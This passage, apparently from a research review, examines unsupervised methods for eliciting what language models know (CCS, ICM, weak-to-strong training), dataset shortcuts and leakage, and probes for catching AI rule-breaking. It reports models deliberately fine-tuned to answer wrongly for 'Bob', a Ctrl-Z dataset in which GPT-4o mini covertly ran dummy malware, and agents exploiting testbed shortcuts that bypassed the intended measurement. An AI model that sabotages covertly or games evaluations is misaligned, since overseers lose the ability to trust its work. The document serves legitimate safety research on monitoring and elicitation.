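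The formula also shows how a distractor can determine the principal component. Suppose truth puts the two halves of a pair at +1 and −1, so the variance along that direction is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A feature that is the same in both halves, such as the length of the review, adds no variance, which is why contrast pairs help so much. But if the combination of "Banana" and the answer puts the halves at +2 and −2, its variance is 16, and the principal component captures that combination instead of truth.

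Balanced data makes truth a more prominent feature. If the right answer is "positive" for a share q of the questions, the variance due to truth is proportional to 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the answers are evenly split but only 0.36 when 90% are positive. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the 2022 experiments used only balanced training data, so the method may depend on the labels it is meant to work without.

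### Normalizing by cluster

Laurito and colleagues propose removing distractors before fitting the probe. Their method averages the activations for the two halves of each pair. In the simplified model of a contrast pair, +t and −t cancel, so the average reflects what the halves share, such as the word "Banana". The method then clusters the pairs by these averages and normalizes each cluster separately. Among the reviews with "Banana", for example, it averages the activations for the texts that answer "positive" and subtracts that average from each of them. This removes the effect of combining "Banana" with "positive", which ordinary normalization leaves in place.

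They repeated several of the Google experiments, mainly on the language model Mistral-7B, and fitted 50 probes in each. The first two rows use IMDB. The other rows use CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, to test the three wordings from the TruthfulQA experiment. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary normalization, then with normalization by cluster.

| Prompt | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
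|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% → 77% | 51% → 81% | 94% |
| Alice's explicit opinion | 56% → 77% | 68% → 69% | 85% |
| Default wording | 66% → 65% | 66% → 66% | 81% |
| Literal instructions | 73% → 74% | 79% → 79% | 81% |
| Professor Smith | 76% → 76% | 79% → 79% | 81% |

The remedy works well when the distracting feature is random words, and it helps CCS when the feature is Alice's opinion. It does not help with differences in prompt wording, as Laurito and colleagues expected, because that case has no distracting feature to remove.

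They also found a weaker distraction effect than Farquhar and colleagues had. When Alice's opinion was explicit, most CCS probes for Mistral-7B classified sentiment no better than chance, but only a few predicted her opinion instead. The result for her implicit opinion did not replicate on any of the three models they tried, and CCS stayed accurate with either kind of normalization. A second team has therefore found evidence of the general problem, but its size depends heavily on the model and the distractor.

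Normalizing by cluster relies on the averages containing no information about the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues say needs more investigation. In sentiment data, for example, both halves of the pair contain the review, so its favourable or unfavourable tone is in the average too. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by tone, every text ending in "positive" would be true in one cluster and false in the other, and normalization would remove truth along with the distractor. This evidently did not happen on a large scale in the IMDB experiments, but a user without labels would struggle to notice if it did. Canavan and colleagues later tried the method on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion added and found no appreciable gain.

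### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The gold label always marks that poem as better, as if the user liked poems about the sun. The task is described only as choosing the better poem. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than random guessing.

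"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" concludes that ICM can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. The test is fairly weak, because nothing in the task identifies the user's preference, and a human judge with the same instructions would fail too. It leaves open what happens when the model knows the right answer and the prompt asks for it, but another feature is more salient. Farquhar and colleagues tried to create that situation.

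In the poem example, weak labels could help the student discover a preference that it could not discover from the consistency of its own answers. A supervisor that picked the poem about the sun 70% of the time would give the student a good chance of discovering it.

### Whether mutual predictability solves the problem

Wen and colleagues accept the objection to CCS that many prominent features satisfy simple consistency rules. They write that ICM addresses it by adding mutual predictability, the requirement that the model can predict each label from the others. This rules out many arbitrary labellings. For example, if the labels depended on whether each review had an even number of words, the model would probably be unable to predict them from one another, so they would score badly.

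A distractor is a problem because the model detects it. Suppose someone ran ICM on 100 reviews that include Alice's random opinion. If the labels copied Alice, the model could predict each one with, say, 99% probability. If they followed the actual sentiment, the probability might be 95%, since some reviews are unclear. The log probabilities would sum to about −1 for Alice's labels and −5 for the sentiment labels, and neither set would contain a contradiction, so ICM's score would favour copying Alice. Mutual predictability makes the problem worse here because it favours the labels that are easiest to predict.

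The wording of the task gives ICM some protection that CCS lacks. Each prompt contains a claim, such as "this review is positive", and the model can use the meaning of those words. This should push the early labels towards sentiment, and those labels should then push later ones the same way, though the effect may be too weak against a strong distractor. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with entirely wrong labels, a Llama 8B model's final accuracy fell only moderately, which suggests that the starting labels matter less than one might expect. This is reassuring when truth is the strongest pattern, but if a distractor were stronger, the search might still arrive at it after starting from a few correct labels.

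ICM's high scores don't show whether it finds truth or the most prominent feature, because its main benchmarks contain no added distractor. The closest evidence comes from Canavan and colleagues' tests of bootstrapping, the substitute for ICM that uses less compute. Bootstrapping did worse when sycophancy or political leaning competed with the right answer, but it was less affected by toxicity than the other label-free methods. Nobody seems to have run the full ICM search on data with such distractors.

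### When weak labels help

Weak labels can rule out a wrong feature even if many of the labels are incorrect. Suppose each of 1,000 reviews ends with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", and a supervisor labels the sentiment of about 70% of them correctly. Sentiment then matches about 700 of the labels. The random word matches about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so the difference is far too large to be chance. A student that follows sentiment with 70% confidence has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61, while one that relies on the random word can do no better than 0.69, the loss for always answering 0.5.

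In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor may therefore mainly need to indicate which of the student's existing concepts is the right one. Fine-tuning on weak labels can also make that concept more prominent, which would explain why the probes that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained on gold labels performed better after this fine-tuning.

This works only if the distractor doesn't also explain the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor copies Alice's random opinion on 60% of the reviews and correctly judges the other 40%. It is still right 70% of the time, because Alice is right on half of the reviews where it copies her. But her opinion matches 80% of the labels, while sentiment matches only 70%, so training on these labels would favour her opinion. A student that could predict exactly when the supervisor copies her would fit the labels even better.

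The OpenAI team tested how much the type of error matters, using linear probes on the SciQ science questions. In one condition, the supervisors used only some of the student's own activations, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. In another, the researchers flipped gold labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as those supervisors. The student did much better than these labels, because it could not predict the errors and they largely averaged out. When the team added random errors to the labels of an easily copied supervisor, the student filtered out the added errors but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes, which brought it back to roughly the supervisor's original accuracy.

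In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which suggests that a small model's errors are not very salient to a large one. Human errors may be more salient. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, including their superstitions. If human supervisors share a misconception, the strong model may already have a feature for it, and that feature would fit their labels better than the truth does. The auxiliary confidence loss might not help, since the answer it reinforces could by then be the misconception.

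## How the construction of a dataset gives answers away

When researchers convert a dataset, they decide which answers to group together and where the wrong answers come from. These choices can leave clues to the gold labels, so a method can score well without finding truth or a rival feature such as an expert's opinion. The model may also have seen the answers before the experiment.

### Answer groups in TruthfulQA

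In the ICM experiments on TruthfulQA, the consistency rule uses the gold labels, although it is supposed to exclude only logical contradictions. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that two answers to the same question must get the same label if their gold labels match, and opposite labels if they differ. The rule therefore reveals how the answers divide into true and false groups, but not which group is which. For a question with eight answers, it leaves only two of the 256 possible labellings.

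Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the leak with the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" Four of the listed answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four have the same gold label. The first three cities are capitals, so a model can easily reject them. Saint Petersburg is harder. It would be the right answer if not for Istanbul, which is larger but lies partly in Asia. Suppose a model judges the four claims as follows (the probabilities are invented):

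| City in the claim | Probability of "True" | Label from this claim alone | Label under the group rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1% | False | False |
| Rome | 2% | False | False |
| Moscow | 5% | False | False |
| Saint Petersburg | 60% | True | False |

When two labels conflict, ICM compares the combinations that the rule allows. For London and Saint Petersburg, "False" for both has a probability of 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.396, and "True" for both has a probability of 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. Leaving aside the effect on other labels, ICM therefore chooses "False" for both. Accuracy on the four claims rises from 75% to 100%, although the model has no new information about Saint Petersburg.

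The model might not need to know any geography. Only one city can be the biggest, so the four claims contradict one another. A prompt that presents all of them as true should make the model less confident in those labels, which lowers their mutual predictability and favours "False" for the whole group. True answers to a TruthfulQA question are often paraphrases of each other, so this clue will usually favour the correct labels.

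Groups also help when no single answer is obvious, because the model can pool its guesses. If it judges 70% of individual answers correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over seven answers to the same question would pick the right group about 87% of the time.

But the rule can backfire. In the simpler methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, the group containing the answer with the highest truth score gets the label "True". If the model gave the correct answer to the city question a probability of only 55%, Saint Petersburg would have the highest score, at 60%, and London, Rome and Moscow would get the label "True" along with it.

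The TruthfulQA scores of ICM (90.9%) and the "consistent" methods are the most likely to be too high. In a note to their summary chart, Shrivastava and colleagues warn that some of this performance might come from leakage. The groups improve the labels used for training, so their effect on test accuracy is indirect. CCS, plain bootstrapping and training on GPT-4o's labels don't use the groups, which makes ICM's leads of 28 points over CCS and 9 points over GPT-4o's labels harder to interpret. The finding that ICM can recover from entirely wrong starting labels also comes from TruthfulQA, where the groups make mistakes easier to correct.

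The leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's success on this dataset, because removing the consistency rule made the results only moderately worse. A cleaner control would form the groups without gold labels, for example by asking a separate model which answers mean the same thing. Researchers could also keep only one answer per question, but that would leave at most 817 items, compared with the 3,560 that Wen and colleagues used for training and testing.

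### Wording that separates true answers from false ones

The older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which TurnTrout criticized, gives answers away through the list of options. An invented list, shown without its question, could be "Nothing happens", "You go blind", "You lose your sight" and "You damage your eyes". Going blind and losing your sight are the same thing, so neither can be the only correct option. The first option is also the odd one out, which makes it a good guess. Both tricks require the whole list, so they matter less when a model judges a single claim.

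Single claims contain clues too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 1,580 answers in the revised version, half of them true. It used only six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- the number of words
- the average length of its tokens
- how varied its vocabulary is

The researchers gave the classifier the answers without the questions, and they kept the two answers to each question together when they split the data for testing. The classifier reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. The negation features mattered most, and without them AUROC fell to 0.592. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This is because the benchmark's questions invite misconceptions, and the correct answer to such a question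 is often "no".

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the answer pairs in the revised version and tested it on the other half, again without the questions. It scored 83%. This is a poor estimate of how much wording alone gives away, because a language model can recognize "Nothing happens if you crack your knuckles" as true without seeing any question. The six features contain no such knowledge, so 69% is a better estimate, though a longer list of features might raise it.

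Models don't necessarily use these clues when they also see the question, as Chandak and colleagues point out. Evans and colleagues found similar scores on the old and new versions, which suggests that models were not relying much on the tricks with lists. But both points are mainly about prompting, and a model trained on gold labels is more likely to learn the clues.

Namjoo and colleagues tested classifiers on 131 new pairs with the usual wording clues reversed. The false answer opens with a negation, hedges or runs long, and the true one is a bare assertion. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the classifier had evidently learned to rely on the wording. After the researchers removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern, a classifier trained on the remaining 476 reached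 45.0%, still below chance.

The ceiling on TruthfulQA may therefore overstate what a model knows. Fine-tuning on gold labels can teach a model that true answers tend to begin with "no", which would contribute to the 92.0% that ICM nearly matched. If so, the comparison is slightly unfair to ICM, whereas the leak through answer groups helps it.

In weak-to-strong training, a small supervisor that trains on gold labels may learn patterns in the wording more easily than the facts, and its labels would then pass those patterns on to the student. The 2023 study didn't use TruthfulQA, but it did use HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a short text. Chandak and colleagues' classifier picked the right ending 87% of the time without seeing the text. BoolQ and PIQA, the two datasets shared by the first papers on CCS and weak-to-strong training, look much better, since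 the six features separate their two classes with AUROCs of only 0.525 and 0.509.

CCS and ICM have no gold labels to learn these clues from, but they could still sort answers by tone. There is little evidence for this. In a forum discussion titled *How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, a user reports that the contrast between "nuanced" and "exaggerated" wording explained much of one set of unsupervised labels. True answers are often more nuanced, so sorting by tone would score fairly well.

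As a control, researchers can run the same method on the answers alone and report that score next to the main one. This works best for datasets such as HellaSwag, where an ending can't be right or wrong without the text before it. For TruthfulQA, researchers could also report results on the 476 cleaned pairs, on which the six features reach an AUROC of only 0.528. In one comparison, 14 models ranked similarly on the cleaned and full sets, with a rank correlation of 0.915.

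Cleaning a dataset removes only the clues that people looked for. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, and models prompted with only the answers do worse on it than on HellaSwag. Yet when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on GoldenSwag's answers, it reached 93%, higher than its score on HellaSwag.

### Shortcuts in the 2026 testbeds

New datasets can have the same kind of problem even when their makers try to prevent it. For the experiment with Claude agents, Wen, Qiu and colleagues made sure a model could not solve the three testbeds just by remembering its pretraining data. They balanced right and wrong code solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard a problem looked, and they took the solutions from many language models to avoid a bias towards one model's style.

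The agents also noticed that, on the mathematics testbed, the most frequent answer to a problem is often the correct one, because correct solutions have to agree on the number while mistakes can lead to many different numbers. Suppose a problem has eight solutions, of which three arrive at the correct answer, 12, and the other five at 7, 9, 10, 15 and 24. Labelling only the solutions with 12 as correct would give all eight the right label, even though most of the solutions are wrong.

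On the code testbed, the agents grouped solutions by the model that had apparently written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. If 80% of one model's solutions were correct and 30% of another's, labeling all of the first model's solutions correct and all of the second's incorrect would be 75% accurate, given equal numbers from each. Solutions from several models were included to prevent a stylistic bias, but this variety created a new clue. The agents also wrote and ran tests for the code. Testing is a sensible way to check code in real work, but here it bypassed both the weak supervisor and the strong student, so a high PGR would not measure how well one had taught the other.

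The researchers had set aside harder test problems to catch methods that only worked on familiar data, but some of the shortcuts worked on those problems too. This can happen because a harder problem changes what the solutions are about but not necessarily how the researchers collected and labelled them. For example, if several models attempt a competition problem, the right answers will still agree with one another.

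The most frequent answer may also help ICM on GSM8K-verification, whose training set contains several solutions to each problem. ICM's prompts can include several of these solutions at once, so agreement among them could influence its labels. Using this agreement may be legitimate, since it is evidence about the right answer. But it comes from the models that wrote the solutions, and ICM is supposed to elicit what the labelling model knows. The ICM paper does not report a baseline that marks the most frequent number as correct, so we can't tell how much of the 77.0% depends on agreement.

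In the testbeds, the shortcuts mainly inflate weak-to-strong scores, because PGR rises with any improvement over the supervisor, whatever its source. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets and then testing them on entirely new ones. The new datasets would have to be built differently as well as cover different subjects. Keeping one solution per problem would remove the clue from frequency, and balancing right and wrong solutions within each author's work would remove the clue from style.

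### Exposure before the experiment

T0 is the clearest case of earlier exposure. It had already trained on nine of the ten CCS datasets, including some of the test items. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages; with T0 included, CCS's lead over zero-shot prompting would have shrunk from 4.0 points to 1.2.

On T0 alone, prompting beat CCS by 13 points, so training on a task with its answers seems to help prompting far more than CCS, probably because it directly shapes the model's outputs. Excluding a model like this is an adequate control when its developers have published what it was trained on. Pretraining data is harder to control for, because it covers much of the internet and few developers publish it.

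Burns and colleagues at OpenAI call their version of the problem pretraining leakage. They think GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form. Even if the exact items were missing, the data included correct human answers to similar questions, and they acknowledge that their results could therefore be too optimistic.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) only partly corrects for exposure to the answers in pretraining. The student and the ceiling model have the same pretraining, so exposure raises both scores. The supervisors in the 2023 study also had the same pretraining data, but a larger model has probably memorized more of it. Some of the gap between supervisor and ceiling may therefore come from memorization, and a student that closes the gap may partly be recalling answers.

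The OpenAI team also conjectures, but had not tested, that exposure helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts may work especially well on tasks the model predicts will appear in text. If the conjecture is true, ICM and bootstrapping gain more from exposure than weak-to-strong training does, because they produce their labels by prompting.

The team used images to test whether weak-to-strong generalization can happen without leakage. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures to train much stronger models, which had been pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels. The stronger models did considerably better than AlexNet. This shows that the effect doesn't require leakage, but it can't show how much leakage contributed to the results on language tasks.

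Wen and colleagues face the same question about ICM. They can't search Llama's pretraining data because Meta has not released it, so they offer four indirect arguments that contamination is not a serious worry.

Their first argument is that the Llama base models did little better than chance when prompted zero-shot, whereas a model that had memorized the answers should do better. But the stray space in the prompts lowered these scores somewhat, and adding a few examples with random labels raised them considerably. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so the low scores were partly due to the models' failure to pick up the format. The argument is also in tension with the case for ICM, which is that zero-shot prompting fails to bring out a model's knowledge. Such prompting could just as easily fail to bring out memorized answers.

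Wen and colleagues also point out that they changed GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, which differ from the originals. This argument is fairly convincing for GSM8K because language models wrote new solutions for the experiment, although a model that remembered the correct final number could still reject many wrong solutions. The argument is weaker for TruthfulQA because the claims are the benchmark's own answers, which its creators published in separate lists of correct and incorrect answers. A model that remembered these lists could judge a claim by recalling which list it came from.

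The third argument relies on earlier research in which Qwen models improved on benchmarks even when their training rewarded answers at random, a sign that they had already seen the data. Llama models did not improve in this way. This is some evidence that they hadn't seen the data, but it doesn't establish that a Llama model has never seen a particular benchmark.

Finally, the data used to train the Claude assistant were certainly not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data. This is the strongest of the four arguments, and it shows that ICM can produce useful labels for examples the model has never seen. However, it applies only to that experiment, not to the near-perfect match with gold labels on TruthfulQA.

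Memorized labels would be a particular problem for ICM because they would satisfy its objective well. If a model remembered which answers TruthfulQA counts as correct, those labels would be easy to predict from one another and would not break any of ICM's rules. The search would then return the gold labels, including the mistaken ones.

The task about bloggers' gender is also open to doubt, even though it is the best evidence that ICM can go beyond human supervision. The blog posts date from 2006 or earlier, and both the posts and the information bloggers gave about themselves were public. A model might have seen some posts next to that information, in which case part of its advantage over the annotators would come from memory. Wen and colleagues don't address this possibility directly in their four arguments.

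Researchers could test for memorization by writing new questions in the same style as the old ones, after a model's pretraining data were collected, and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. If the new questions were equally difficult, a much lower score on them would suggest that the model had relied on exposure to the old ones. Researchers could also repeat the experiments on a model with public pretraining data, such as OLMo, and search the data for the test items. That search would find exact copies but could easily miss the reworded versions that the OpenAI team was worried about.

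## Datasets built without the convenient properties

Better wording and newer questions can make a score more trustworthy, but the dataset may still be much easier than a task nobody can grade. In real use, a model may have learned to repeat a particular human mistake, nearly all the examples may have the same answer, and some may have no answer. Researchers can create these difficulties in data with known gold labels and measure how much each method's performance drops.

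### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues changed language models so that they answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". Each of the twelve datasets for these "quirky" models has two full sets of labels, the correct ones and Bob's, which follow a simple rule.

| Source | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon polarity | Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
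| SciQ | Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes, if it appears in the supporting passage |
| SNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict the other? | "Contradict", if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| City facts (three datasets) | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? (one of the three) | Yes, if it is east of Greenwich |
| Goodreads | Did this author write this book? | Yes, if the first name is right |
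| Arithmetic (five datasets) | Is this result correct? | Yes, if its first digit is one too high |

Bob would accept 22+59=91 and reject the correct sum, 22+59=81. His mistakes are more realistic than random errors, since a hurried reader might well judge a review by its cheerful words. The source datasets also happen to connect two lines of research, because Amazon polarity was on the original CCS list and SciQ was on the weak-to-strong list.

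Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models. In their most demanding test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested it on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would give Bob's answers. The best probe, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached an average AUROC of 0.79, which they report as recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. When they trained and tested the probe on questions of every difficulty, it recovered 89% of the gap. Even when the models give the wrong answer, they evidently still represent the correct one, most reliably in their middle layers.

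CCS and the top principal component each recovered 54% in the same test. Because they need no labels, they could also train on the hard questions and on Bob's prompts, but doing so lowered recovery to 15% for CCS and 36% for the principal component. A likely reason is that "what the named person would answer" is also consistent and confident, so a probe trained on data with both names can learn that instead of truth. An advantage of both methods was that they rarely switched to Bob's answers in the later layers, as probes fitted with labels sometimes did.

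The results also depended on the prompts. When Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt for each dataset with at least ten varied ones, CCS's recovery on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to about zero. It rose to 52% when they ended every prompt with the same question, which asked whether the statement was factually correct.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without recovering the right ones. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. The best version of this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

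These results may overstate how well the methods would work on ordinary models. The fine-tuning used gold labels for Alice, which could make truth easier to find than in a base model without this fine-tuning, and the prompt identifies the unreliable context by name. Mallen and colleagues also describe a case their test does not cover, in which a model might never track the truth, only something that agrees with it on every question people can check. Fitting a probe to such questions would not favor the truth over this substitute.

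### Three convenient properties

Canavan and colleagues changed the data rather than the model. They argue that standard test sets are convenient in three ways: no feature is more prominent than truth, both answers are equally common in training, and every item has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

| Data | Task | What makes it inconvenient | Llama 3.1 model |
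|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with added features | Pick the correct one of two solutions | A professor's opinion, odd punctuation or a change of tense singles out one solution at random | 8B |
| LIAR | Judge whether a political statement is accurate | The statement's political leaning competes with its accuracy | 8B |
| Civil Comments | Judge whether a comment on a news site is, say, sexually explicit | Another feature, such as toxicity, competes | 8B |
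| GSM8K, unbalanced | Judge a single solution | Anywhere from 0% to 100% of the training solutions are correct | 8B |
| Ctrl-Z | Rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe | 8B and 70B |
| GSM8K with Political Ideologies | Judge solutions and political claims | The political claims have no correct answer | 70B |

They compared three kinds of prompting (zero-shot, with random labels, and bootstrapped) with three kinds of probe (CCS, the top principal component, and random probes). The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Prompts and probes with access to gold labels served as ceilings. None of the methods let the model reason in writing before it answered.

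### When another feature is more prominent

The first challenge extends the earlier tests with random words and Alice's opinions to more natural distractors and more methods. In the altered GSM8K, the prompt contains a problem, two solutions and a remark that a professor said the answer is a certain number. The professor agrees with the right solution half the time, so the remark doesn't help identify it. The remark still lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when one solution had extra exclamation marks and other odd punctuation, and within 2 points when the distractor was a change of tense.

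Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model. This is plausible but partly circular, since the drop in accuracy is also their evidence for the salience. An independent measure of salience, such as how much the activations vary with each feature, would test this better. When a model sees only one problem, the professor's opinion is also some evidence about the answer. A method that uses the whole dataset could in principle detect that this professor is wrong half the time.

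The results on LIAR are more worrying, because nobody added anything to the statements. They come from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and each has two labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions mostly matched the political labels, as they should. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched the political labels more than the accuracy labels.

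The model's errors followed a political pattern, whereas ignorance alone would produce scattered errors. Ignorance may still have lowered accuracy, since some of these statements may be about facts that an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know. A user without gold labels would see confident, orderly answers and could easily mistake them for judgments of accuracy.

Civil Comments gave a similar result. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The examples in bootstrapped prompting include the wording of the task, which may have kept it predicting explicitness rather than toxicity, but including the task wording was not enough on LIAR.

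### When nearly every example has the same answer

Someone who wants to catch an AI system breaking rules will mostly have examples of it behaving well. Contrast-based probes should work poorly on such data, because when the training claims are all true or all false, subtracting the averages removes the effect of truth along with the effect of the last word.

Only half of this prediction held on GSM8K. CCS and the principal component did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all were incorrect, they did about as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The model may represent some incorrect solutions as correct, which would make the data less one-sided, but it presumably also represents some correct solutions as incorrect, and the probes still did much worse on the all-correct data.

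The Ctrl-Z data come closer to a real monitoring task. Each item is a sequence of ten commands from GPT-4o mini, which was either doing an assigned job or using the job as cover to download and run dummy malware. Filtering left 3,438 sequences from 157 jobs, and no job appeared in both training and test data.

With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe detected malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. This probe is fitted to comparisons of numbers, not to the training sequences, so their balance can't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model. With the 8B model, however, it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 from balanced data.

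Even a score of 0.87 would be hard to use, because a random safe sequence would look more suspicious than a random malicious one 13% of the time. If one sequence in a thousand were malicious, a reviewer working from most to least suspicious would read about 130 safe ones on average before finding it.

The unsupervised methods did poorly on this dataset even when half of the training sequences were safe, so imbalance isn't the only problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, attributes this to prominent but irrelevant features such as length. The data also contain a clue to the label, as converted datasets often do. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A probe trained on gold labels could learn to recognize that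 model's style, which would make the ceiling too high.

For both datasets, the researchers gave the unsupervised probes whichever sign produced the higher AUROC. A user whose data contained no malicious sequences would have nothing to check the sign against, so the reported scores are, if anything, higher than that user should expect.

### Claims without a correct answer

Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods are confident only when a question has a settled answer. They mixed GSM8K math solutions with political claims, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. GPT-4o mini rewrote the political claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A good method should give correct solutions high truth scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between.

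They measured this with what they call relative confidence. If G stands for the scores on GSM8K and P for those on the political claims, it is

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

The denominator is the variance of all the scores together when both kinds of item are equally common. Suppose a method scores correct solutions +4 and incorrect ones −4, so Var(G) is 16. If its scores for the political claims cluster around 0 with a variance of 1, relative confidence is 8 / 8.5, or 94%. If the political claims are also split between +4 and −4, it is 50%. If the method instead only separates mathematics from politics, with average scores 8 apart and a variance of 1 in each group, relative confidence is about 3%.

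Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two averages are equal, 60% means the scores for solutions are only about 1.2 times as spread out as the scores for political opinions.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely sorted the items by the dataset they came from. Bootstrapped prompting labeled the mathematics items well but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. It had labeled an opinion as a fact and then used its own labels as examples in each later round.

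Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial. Its two kinds of text differ so much that a method could easily sort them by source. The mixture also covers only one kind of unanswerable item, political value judgments, which nobody can settle. A hard research question may well have an answer that the model hasn't learned, and a method could handle one kind of item properly and fail on the other.

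### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first is an ensemble that adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or the leading principal components. The most prominent feature may be the wrong one, but they hoped that truth would be among the next hundred or so. In a version that uses voting, each probe labels the training set, and the ensemble adds the probe if its labels agree with the running total on more than half of the examples and subtracts it otherwise.

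The second remedy uses a few trustworthy labels from an easy task to find the right feature in the hard one. One method trains a single probe jointly on the CCS loss for the hard data and on gold labels for the number comparisons. Another weights each probe in an ensemble by its performance on the comparisons, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about twenty times the weight of one with 0.6.

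On LIAR, only ensembles of principal components tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning. On Civil Comments they failed, as did most other methods, and on the mixture of mathematics and politics, the version weighted by easy labels was less accurate on the mathematics. No remedy worked on all three challenges. An occasional success is of limited use because a user without gold labels couldn't tell whether a new task was more like LIAR or Civil Comments.

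The study left out fine-tuning, weak labels and the full ICM search, so it can't show how these difficulties would affect weak-to-strong training. Another remedy, which Canavan and colleagues mention but didn't try, is to label the training data roughly with zero-shot prompting and then resample it until the answers are balanced. They warn that a prominent distractor could make those rough labels unreliable too.

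### From easy questions to harder ones

The easy-to-hard probe succeeded on the commands, but a broader study gives reason for caution about treating easy labels as the best solution. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, fine-tuned models on questions of one difficulty and tested them on all the others.

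They estimated each question's difficulty from the public results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, including GSM8K. They fitted a simpler form of the item response model that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels. In this form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups. They then trained seven Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time.

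Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the difference grew. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the next easiest groups but much worse from the middle of the range upwards. Sometimes a model scored lower after training than it had zero-shot. On BIG-Bench Hard, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, but the Llama models mostly did not.

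The groups were small, which may account for some of this. GSM8K's 1,319 questions gave about 132 per group, and the smallest benchmark gave about 76. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, which left less for fine-tuning to bring out than in a base model. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to the quirky models, leaving the models themselves unchanged at that stage, and found that training only on easy questions made the probes slightly worse on hard ones.

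It may matter more for this field that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with school grade, expert ratings, length and the number of reasoning steps, and found mostly weak correlations. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

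Kordi and colleagues take this as a reason to measure difficulty by models alone, but a fair test of easy-to-hard training would choose its easy questions by what people can answer. People can reliably label questions that are easy for them, and some of those will be hard for the model. A training set that humans can label may therefore cover a wider range of difficulty for the model than the easiest of the ten groups does.

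### What a common test would need

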